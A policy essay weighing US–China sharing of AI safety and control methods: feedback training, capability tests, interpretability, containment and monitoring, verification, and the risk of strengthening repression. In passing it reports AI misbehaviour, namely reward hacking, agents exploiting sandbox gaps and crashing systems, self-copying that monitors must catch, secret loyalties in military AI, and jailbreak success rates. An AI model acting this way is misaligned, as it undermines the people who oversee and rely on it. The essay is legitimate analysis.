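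Developers can already encrypt a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and keep the key inside a tamper-resistant chip, so that a stolen copy of the encrypted file is useless. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a thief who copies them at that moment gets a working model. Many developers, including leading Chinese ones, also publish their weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that such open models lagged less than a year behind the best closed ones.

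Nobody has built a comparable lock against a misbehaving AI system. Developers combine several weaker methods, and a government would have to consider each separately before sharing it.

### What could go wrong

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe three kinds of risk from cooperation. It could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They split the first risk in two, because a government may worry that joint research will advance everyone's AI, or that its rival will benefit more than it does.

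The simple coded lock of 1962 carried almost none of these risks. The table shows how six AI methods compare.

| Method | What a rival could gain | What sharing could reveal | Can it pass on paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | More useful and obedient models | Valuable training data, if the developer shares more than the principle | The principle can; good results take practice |
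| Tests for dangerous capabilities | A target to train for, and ways to draw out a model's skills | Knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks | Mostly |
| Interpretability | Ideas for more efficient models | Details of the model under study | Findings can; the skill takes practice |
| Containment and shutdown | Confidence to use AI agents more widely | Weak points in the sharer's own defenses | General rules can; a secure setup takes practice |
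| Verification | Very little capability | Details of chips, data centers and their security | Only partly, because both sides need to test the tools |
| Shared risk procedures | Very little capability | Very little, if they stay general | Yes |

### Training on human feedback

Developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). People should prefer an answer that scores two points higher about 88 percent of the time. Developers then adjust the main model so that its answers get higher scores.

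Training a model on human ratings can teach it to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, but it can also teach it to write better code. Bucknall and colleagues use it as their example of a safety technique that also improves performance. In RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), Karson Elmgren adds that the raters can reward any values they like, including Communist Party ideology.

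Chinese companies routinely train models on human ratings, a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, so it is too late to keep the principle from China. Companies still keep their ratings and their instructions to raters private. Their engineers have also learned to notice when training for higher scores is making a model behave worse. This tacit knowledge would help a rival most, and an American company would be least willing to share it.

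Human feedback is an unreliable way to control a model, because the model may find a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause of the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team called it "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective" in a June paper. American and Chinese engineers therefore have the same problem, and neither side has a finished solution to share.

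### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators test whether a model could help with a cyberattack by giving it tasks such as breaking into a practice network and counting how often it succeeds. They also try to get the model's best performance, since a model that fails a badly worded test may still be dangerous. The techniques they use for this can also be useful outside testing. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and that some developers later built the instruction into their products.

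Suppose an American laboratory gives a Chinese laboratory 500 automatically scored hacking exercises. The Chinese engineers could use them to decide whether a model is safe to release. They could also run the model on the exercises thousands of times, keep the successful attempts and train the model on those. The American laboratory could not prevent this or even find out about it.

One side could share the software for running tests and leave out the dangerous questions. Britain's AI Security Institute and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation have both released such software, and the international network of safety institutes used both programs in a trial. The two sides could also use a secure computer that runs one side's model on the other's secret test and releases only the score. Early trials suggest that this can keep the questions private, according to Bucknall and colleagues. They consider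 joint tests of actual models riskier, because the partner may need privileged access to the models.

Outsiders can also test any model that a company offers to the public. Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, did not need the US government to share anything before it began monitoring models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes this work, which covers cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

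### Interpretability

A model turns text into long lists of numbers that change from one layer to the next. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to, for example, a place name or an attempt to deceive. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behavior changes. If this worked reliably, developers could check whether a model was concealing something without trusting its answers.

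A discovery about how models work can also suggest how to build better ones. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere designed H3, an architecture that needs less computation to handle long texts, with help from a finding about how models copy patterns from earlier in a text. Elmgren notes that such systems are no safer than earlier ones but suit developers with limited computing power, such as Chinese companies under American export controls.

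This makes interpretability hard to classify in advance, because nobody can tell which finding will lead to a more efficient model. But interpretability researchers publish a great deal and can practice on open models, so China gets many of the ideas anyway. An official exchange would add most if it covered the inner workings of a company's unreleased model, but the company would have good reason to refuse to share them.

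### Containment and shutdown

Developers run risky AI agents in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from other systems. They give each agent only the passwords it needs and keep the off switch out of its reach. A second, more trusted model can read each proposed action and pass suspicious ones to a person for approval.

The general rules come from ordinary computer security and are easy to put in a manual. The details are more sensitive. A list of what the monitor looks for would help an attacker evade it, and might help a future model do the same if the list were in its training data. Building a sandbox without gaps also takes experience, because one forgotten network connection can defeat the other protections.

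Chinese laboratories already have some of that experience. Colville, an analyst at the Australian research institute ASPI, found that their technical papers describe agents exploiting network access that their sandboxes allowed and, in some cases, crashing internal systems. None of the papers report an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or attacking an outside organization. A Chinese standards report on AI agents also covers limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

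A rival with better containment might put AI agents in charge of more important work, much as American officials worried that locks would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons readier for use. Elmgren compares sharing containment methods to giving a driver better brakes. He fears that China might then put slightly safer but still unreliable systems into its armed forces, where a failure could start a crisis.

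Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could test monitoring systems together with less risk than testing models. Without having to bring their best models, both countries could run their monitors on the same invented logs, some of which show an agent copying itself to another computer, and compare how many of those each monitor catches.

Real software flaws would be harder to discuss, because the laboratory that receives the details may pass them on. The Chinese developer Z.ai published a list of flaws found by its model GLM-5.3, and said the flaws were already public. It later took the list down, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. An American company that told Z.ai which flaw an agent had used to escape would have to assume that Chinese officials might learn of the flaw before everyone had fixed it.

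### Verifying what a rival is running

The methods described so far help a government control its own AI. Verification lets it check what the other government, or that country's companies, claim about their AI.

Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model only on certain data. It saved a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. To test the claim, an inspector chooses some intervals at random, repeats the training for each one and checks that the result closely matches the next saved copy. If 5 percent of the intervals are false and the inspector checks 60 of them, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. The developer could still have trained a different model in a building the inspector does not know about, so someone would also have to keep track of the chips.

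Learning how to inspect data centers would add little to what a rival's AI can do. The inspection itself would reveal more, since an inspector counting chips also sees how the owner protects the data center. Some proposed devices would measure computing without depending on the design of the chips. They would keep some of that information secret, much as a signal filter protected bomb designs in 1988.

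A partner could also hide a flaw in the tool and use it to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Both sides would still need to build and test the tools together, because neither would rely on a device that only the other understood. Much of this technology is at an early stage. Methods for proving mathematically that software meets a specification are far from ready for large language models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists verification as a subject for research.

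### Shared risk procedures

A risk procedure specifies what a developer must do and when. For example, a company may promise to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Governments could also agree on what counts as an AI incident, which an incident channel needs anyway.

Such rules are easy to share in writing, and many are already public. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 developers, none of them Chinese. Most of these policies describe capabilities that would require new safeguards. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in 2024.

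The United States could also learn from China's experience with incident reporting. When Elmgren wrote in January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing how a reporting system should work. Companies that had reported under the Chinese rules could say what was worth reporting and what only produced paperwork.

Procedures can still cause political trouble. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments and companies often use international standards to favor their own products. Written rules also show little about how companies behave. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released by September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.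 The companies may have tested others privately, and the firm gave no comparable figure for American developers.

### Is it safer to leave out the technology?

Elmgren recommends that the United States limit its cooperation with China to subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, and avoid technical cooperation that could help China catch up. Bucknall and colleagues also favor shared procedures, but they consider research on verification suitable too, although it is highly technical. They expect more difficulty with evaluations and with shared infrastructure, meaning computers and software, but do not advise governments to avoid either.

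Elmgren's rule is quicker and easier for an official to apply than asking what each exchange would reveal, but it gives worse answers. It would discourage a joint test of monitoring software even if the test revealed nothing important about either side's models. It would also allow the two sides to discuss dangerous capabilities, though the discussion might show which attacks each military feared most.

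Procedures also depend on technical methods. The United States and China could agree that no model may copy itself to other computers without permission, but the agreement would offer little protection if China's test for such copying missed half the cases. If the United States knew a better test and kept it secret, it would remain exposed to an accident it could have helped to prevent.

Elmgren concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques on their own eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. That is a good reason to protect an unpublished training method, but not to withhold a safety test that China could soon copy from a public paper.

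He also uses the history of nuclear locks to argue for building relationships early, but that history supports technical contact more than he acknowledges. The United States passed on the idea of the lock after very little contact, and the trust behind its later projects with Russia came largely from technical work, as Ding's theory would predict. Bucknall and colleagues also go beyond the surviving evidence when they write that Washington shared "basic designs" for the locks. That evidence shows only that Washington passed on the principle.

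Neither publication settles whether a particular exchange is worthwhile. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation but deliberately leave the benefits of each method for others to study. An exchange about containment could prevent more accidents than one about watermarks on AI-generated pictures, even if it is riskier.

### A locked bomb and an obedient AI

A permissive action link adds nothing to a bomb's yield, but an AI system that follows instructions reliably is more useful, even if the underlying model stays the same. A bank that would not let an unreliable agent handle payments might let a reliable one do so, and an army might do the same with drones. Sharing control methods with a rival can therefore also give it more useful AI.

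This is less true of methods that mainly burden the developer. A monitor that stops an agent whenever it tries to copy itself slows the work down and attracts few customers. A rival would gain little commercially from such a monitor, but its companies also have little reason to develop one. Sharing methods that customers want, such as training a model to follow instructions, gives more away and is less necessary, because companies will develop them anyway. The best candidates for sharing are thus safeguards that protect outsiders but burden the developer, though the recipient may need reasons beyond commercial gain to use them.

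The White House controlled the secrets of its nuclear locks and could decide what to tell Moscow. It has less control over AI safety methods, because academics and companies have published much of what they know and private companies hold most of the rest. An American president who wanted to give China the best containment methods would need OpenAI or Anthropic to agree, and either company could publish many of its methods without a treaty. The US government may therefore have less to offer than China expects.

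Weapons laboratories could design a lock for a warhead and expect it to work for years. But AI developers release new models every few months, and a monitor that works on one may fail on the next. The two sides would therefore need to keep sharing methods, through regular contact or a steady exchange of publications.

### How reliable are the methods?

Someone guessing the code to a six-digit nuclear lock that disabled the weapon after ten wrong tries had a one in 100,000 chance of opening it. The *International AI Safety Report* of November 2025 found that skilled attackers could get past the safeguards on AI models about half the time when they had ten attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 7 percent of the time, and at least one of 50 would succeed 97 percent of the time. A capable thief would have bypassed the nuclear lock instead of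 guessing, but that meant cutting into a warhead, whereas attacking an AI model only requires typing prompts.

Safeguards are getting better. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to break through its safeguards as the other. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. Developers respond by adding layers of safeguards. Three layers that each missed one attack in ten would together miss one in 1,000 if their failures were unrelated, but an attack that gets past one AI monitor may well get past the next.

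These figures mostly concern misuse by people, and the evidence about models escaping control is less encouraging. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so changes in the tests may explain part of the rise. Still, nobody can yet claim anything close to the one-in-a-million standard that American engineers set for a warhead in an accident.

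No AI control method is reliable yet, which weakens the case for handing one over but strengthens the case for joint research. In 1962 the United States had a working switch for nuclear weapons that it could describe to the Soviet Union. With AI, the United States and China would mostly be comparing unfinished methods, and a Chinese result could be as useful as an American one.

### Who in China could use the help?

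Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in the six months before May 2024, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia AI later counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The counts are weak evidence of the papers' quality, but they show that many people in China could understand and use an idea from an American paper.

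Most of these research groups are at universities. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* found that independent safety organizations in China have almost no money, partly because charity law favors state-approved work. A method that reached a university might therefore take some time to reach the companies that run the most powerful models.

Chinese officials have also paid more attention to loss of control. A state-affiliated research institute ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because the institute thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In September 2026, however, China's AI regulator drew attention to the risk. The country's latest safety framework, from the same month, covers models that deceive their evaluators or obtain access without permission, but does not require companies to run particular tests on more capable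 models.

Elmgren noted in January 2025 that China had no official counterpart to the American AI safety institute, though he did not think this needed to prevent contact. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a group of Chinese institutions launched a network the following month that describes itself as China's counterpart. Specialists are also meeting without waiting for their governments. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) alongside Western researchers. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed its technical staff, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026).

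## Would helping an autocracy control its AI also strengthen its repression?

When American officials consider sharing an AI control method with China, they mostly ask what the United States could lose. People living under the Chinese government could lose something too. A method that makes AI systems obey whoever runs them may also help a government use those systems against its own citizens. The argument has four steps:

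1. Rulers depend on soldiers, police officers and officials, who may refuse an order.
2. AI systems could take over some of their work.
3. Rulers will hand over the most sensitive work only if they trust the systems to obey.
4. Methods that make AI systems obey therefore remove an obstacle to repression.

History supports the claim that rulers depend on people who may refuse orders, though a ruler with enough obedient units can carry out a crackdown without those who refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army based near Beijing, refused to lead his troops into the city against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. Other commanders obeyed, and the army crushed the protests. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed.

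*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats this dependence as a check on governments. Security forces can refuse particular orders, and they also limit how badly a government can treat the part of the population they come from. Automation would weaken both restraints. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a dictator could build a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots that suppress uprisings. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar similarly argue that a small group trying to seize power, even in a democracy, might need only AI systems loyal to its leader where it once needed thousands of supporters. These are all predictions about future systems, and no government is known to have such a force.

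The claim that rulers will wait for obedient systems is less certain. A facial recognition error harms an innocent person, and the ruler may never hear of it, but a malfunctioning armed robot can kill the ruler's own supporters. Davidson and his coauthors also warn that someone could build a secret loyalty into a military AI system, so that it passes every test and later helps that person take power. Control methods therefore probably matter more for armed machines and for AI agents with wide access than for surveillance.

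### How a warhead lock differs

A coded lock on a warhead also protects a ruler from disobedient officers, the danger that led the Soviet Communist Party to watch its army so closely. If China asked for American locks because of Tiananmen, its leaders may have wanted both to prevent an unauthorized launch and to keep a mutinous commander from bargaining with a nuclear weapon, and the locks would have served both purposes. Tiananmen explains less of China's interest if the first request came in 1982, as Hecker reports.

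But while American warhead locks might have helped the party survive a split in the army, they would not have helped it find a protester or replace General Xu. A method that makes AI agents reliable could help with both, because the same agents could guard a power station or search private messages for critics of the government.

### AI and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps the Chinese government suppress protest comes from *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and compared these with about three million government purchasing contracts. Police and other public security agencies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with firms that make facial-recognition AI. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30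 million people.

Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centered on a city) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

To find out whether the technology worked, the economists could not simply compare places with more and less AI, because police bought it where there had been trouble. They used the weather instead. Thunder or poor visibility can affect whether people take to the streets, whatever software the police own. The economists identified the weather that made local unrest more likely when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether that weather had less effect where the police already had more AI. Leaving out their other controls, the estimate was:

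effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

Here *A* is the police's accumulated AI contracts, in standard deviations above or below the average. Where police had an average number of AI contracts, weather one standard deviation more favorable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where *A* was one standard deviation higher, the effect fell by a quarter, to 0.69. When police had bought surveillance cameras along with the AI, the effect fell by more than half.

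The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, ranging from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Police also chose where to buy AI, so other local changes could explain part of the result. But AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no clear effect, which makes general modernization a less likely cause.

Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new staff worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI is therefore already replacing some police work, though a patrol officer is much easier to replace than a general who must decide whether to fire on a crowd. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

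However, their study provides little evidence about control methods. A program that matches faces has no passwords to misuse and will not try to avoid being shut down, so police could use it without the control methods that developers need for AI agents. The results show that AI can strengthen repression, but not that a lack of control methods was holding the police back.

### Training chatbots to follow the party

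China's rules for chatbots are more closely connected to control methods. Since August 2023, AI-generated content has had to follow "socialist core values" and may not threaten national unity or the government's authority. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, collect reports on how the regulator enforces this. Developers reportedly have to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the party.

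Developers can use the same methods to teach a model to refuse dangerous questions and political ones, and they decide which subjects to block. If an American company taught a Chinese one to make refusals harder to evade, it would be harder for a terrorist to get a bomb recipe from the Chinese company's model, and for a student to learn about Tiananmen.

Better control could also make manipulation harder to notice. After Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, its political tone shifted, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions. Some of these changes also led Grok to praise Hitler, which drew attention to them. With a more precise method, the company might have changed the chatbot's politics without the scandal. Ball and Hackemann use this case to show that private companies can misuse control methods too.

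### What AI does badly for autocrats

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that AI is much better at identifying people the police already suspect than at predicting who will become a dissident. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and judges each person correctly 99 percent of the time. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 of those it flags is a threat. The police must then ignore most of the alerts or harass thousands of people who had posed no threat.

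They conclude that better AI cannot solve this problem, but their arithmetic does not prove it, because with 99.999 percent accuracy the same system would flag only about ten innocent people. Their other reasons are stronger. People change their behavior once they know what the system looks for, and local officials report whatever numbers will please their superiors in the capital.

Iran's experience supports Anastasopoulos and Lian. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. By their account, the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. It still needed people willing to shoot. Robots that replaced those people would not have to predict anyone's behavior, so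 the limits of prediction would do little to prevent this kind of violence.

### What would change if the United States refused to help?

People who favor sharing control methods reply that autocracies would develop or copy them anyway. This is clearly true of chatbot censorship, where an American refusal to help would change almost nothing. Chinese companies already train models on approved answers and filter the models' output. Financial Times journalists watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann rate filters and hidden instructions as the easiest controls to misuse, because they need little computing power or expertise.

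The answer is partly a guess for AI agents and armed robots. If refusing to help delayed China by only a few months, it could save a protest movement that arose in that time, but it would matter little to people who expect to live under the same government for decades. A ten-year delay would protect them much more, but few people in the field expect a lead to last that long.

Even a short delay is hard to achieve while American companies publish so many of their methods. *The Alignment Trap*, an online essay, suggests keeping some safety and control research private. That might slow an autocrat down, but it would also keep the research from developers trying to prevent accidents and from outsiders who could find mistakes in it. A few companies would then have the best control methods, and concentrated control over powerful AI is one of the dangers Davidson and his coauthors describe.

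Supporters of sharing also point out that an AI system nobody controls endangers the ruler's subjects as well as people abroad. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd because he thinks it is wrong, but there is no reason to expect a faulty robot's errors to favor the crowd. The robot's unreliability protects people only if it leads the ruler not to use it.

The effect of withholding control methods therefore depends largely on whether rulers deploy AI systems they don't fully trust. If they wait, withholding the methods protects their citizens from automated police and everyone else from accidents. If they deploy the systems anyway, their citizens face both repression and accidents.

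Rulers seem to accept errors in automated systems when those errors harm citizens, but not when they could destroy the rulers themselves. During the pandemic, Chinese officials relied on health codes, a phone-based system that decided who could travel, even though it quarantined some people without a clear explanation. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest. Soviet leaders, by contrast, would not risk letting Perimeter, their backup nuclear launch system, fire automatically.

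If this pattern holds for AI, withholding help would do little to limit surveillance and censorship but might delay robot soldiers and police. That possible delay is the critics' strongest argument against sharing. But robot soldiers and police are also among the systems whose failure foreigners have most reason to fear, so the help that would best prevent an international accident could also be the most useful to a ruler who wants obedient enforcers.

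### Which methods would help a police state least?

The table compares five kinds of help. Nobody has measured their effect on repression, so the last two columns are judgments.

| Help | What it prevents | Possible use in repression | Effect of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Misunderstanding after an accident | Very little | Other countries learn of dangers later |
| Tests for hazards such as help with pathogens | Release of a dangerous model | Little, since political tests already exist | More dangerous releases, if Chinese tests are worse |
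| Containment and shutdown | An AI agent escaping or damaging other systems | Indirect: police could trust agents with more work | More accidents, or fewer agents in use |
| Making refusals harder to evade | Criminal use of a model | Direct: censorship becomes harder to evade | Both kinds of refusal stay weaker |
| Training for obedience | An AI system ignoring its operators | Direct: loyal enforcers and officials | Probably a short delay |

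Incident warnings are the easiest kind of help to defend, because they share facts about an accident without sharing any method of control. The main risk is how the governments define an incident. A government could call an activist's use of AI an attack and ask for the activist's name. An agreement limited to technical failures and serious physical or economic damage would make such a request easier to refuse.

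A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is also of little use to secret police. It may have the same format as a political test, a long list of questions and a score, but the Chinese regulator already has that format.

Containment is harder to judge. A sandbox that keeps an agent from reaching other countries' computers protects foreigners directly and does not make the agent more loyal. But a police chief who knows that an agent cannot damage his own files may let it read everyone's mail. The recipient could also take a monitor built to read an agent's messages and use it on people's messages, although it would have to retrain the monitor first.

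Training AI systems for obedience helps a repressive ruler most directly. Developers could instead train them to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, as Davidson and his coauthors recommend. They could also require several officials to approve a dangerous order, which would restore some of the chance for people to refuse that automation removes. But American engineers who share these methods cannot choose the rules another government gives its AI. That government could remove the limits or apply its own law, which may permit the repression.

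### Could the donor attach conditions?

The United States could help on the condition that the recipient not use that help for domestic policing or censorship. Nunn-Lugar had a human rights condition, and Belarus lost its certification under it, but that program paid for work year by year, so Washington could stop paying. Washington cannot take back a method once Chinese engineers have learned it. A threat to end cooperation would work only if the recipient still expected to learn something valuable.

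Inspectors would also struggle to detect a violation. To find out whether police drones used an American training method, they would need access to the drones' software and training records. But the Chinese developers could still say, perhaps truthfully, that they had invented the method themselves. Russia refused to let Americans monitor the loading of a plutonium store that the United States had paid for, and a government would probably guard the systems it uses to repress its opponents even more closely.

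Outsiders can check public chatbots more easily. Ball and Hackemann call for standard sets of questions that would measure, without the developer's help, which information a model suppresses. Existing tests cover only a few countries and subjects. Better tests would show whether censorship had increased after an exchange, but not whether the exchange had caused the increase. They would also reveal nothing about systems that only the police can use.

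A donor could instead refuse to work with police agencies or the firms that supply them. Of the 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms that Beraja and colleagues identified, 1,095 had at least one public security contract. A donor could use purchasing records to screen firms roughly, if China kept publishing them. But engineers change jobs, and a firm without a police contract today may win one next year. Help for a company's safety team, like money, might also free the company's own engineers for police work.

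The donor could also offer tools that protect citizens. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) criticize mainstream AI research for paying little attention to safeguards such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. A health ministry might welcome this technique, but a police force that wants to identify protesters would have no reason to install it.

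Conditions on human rights could also conflict with Brundage and Werner's proposed assurance that Washington did not intend to use AI to destabilize Communist Party rule. Chinese leaders would probably see a ban on using AI against dissidents as an attempt to weaken the party, which the assurance was supposed to rule out.
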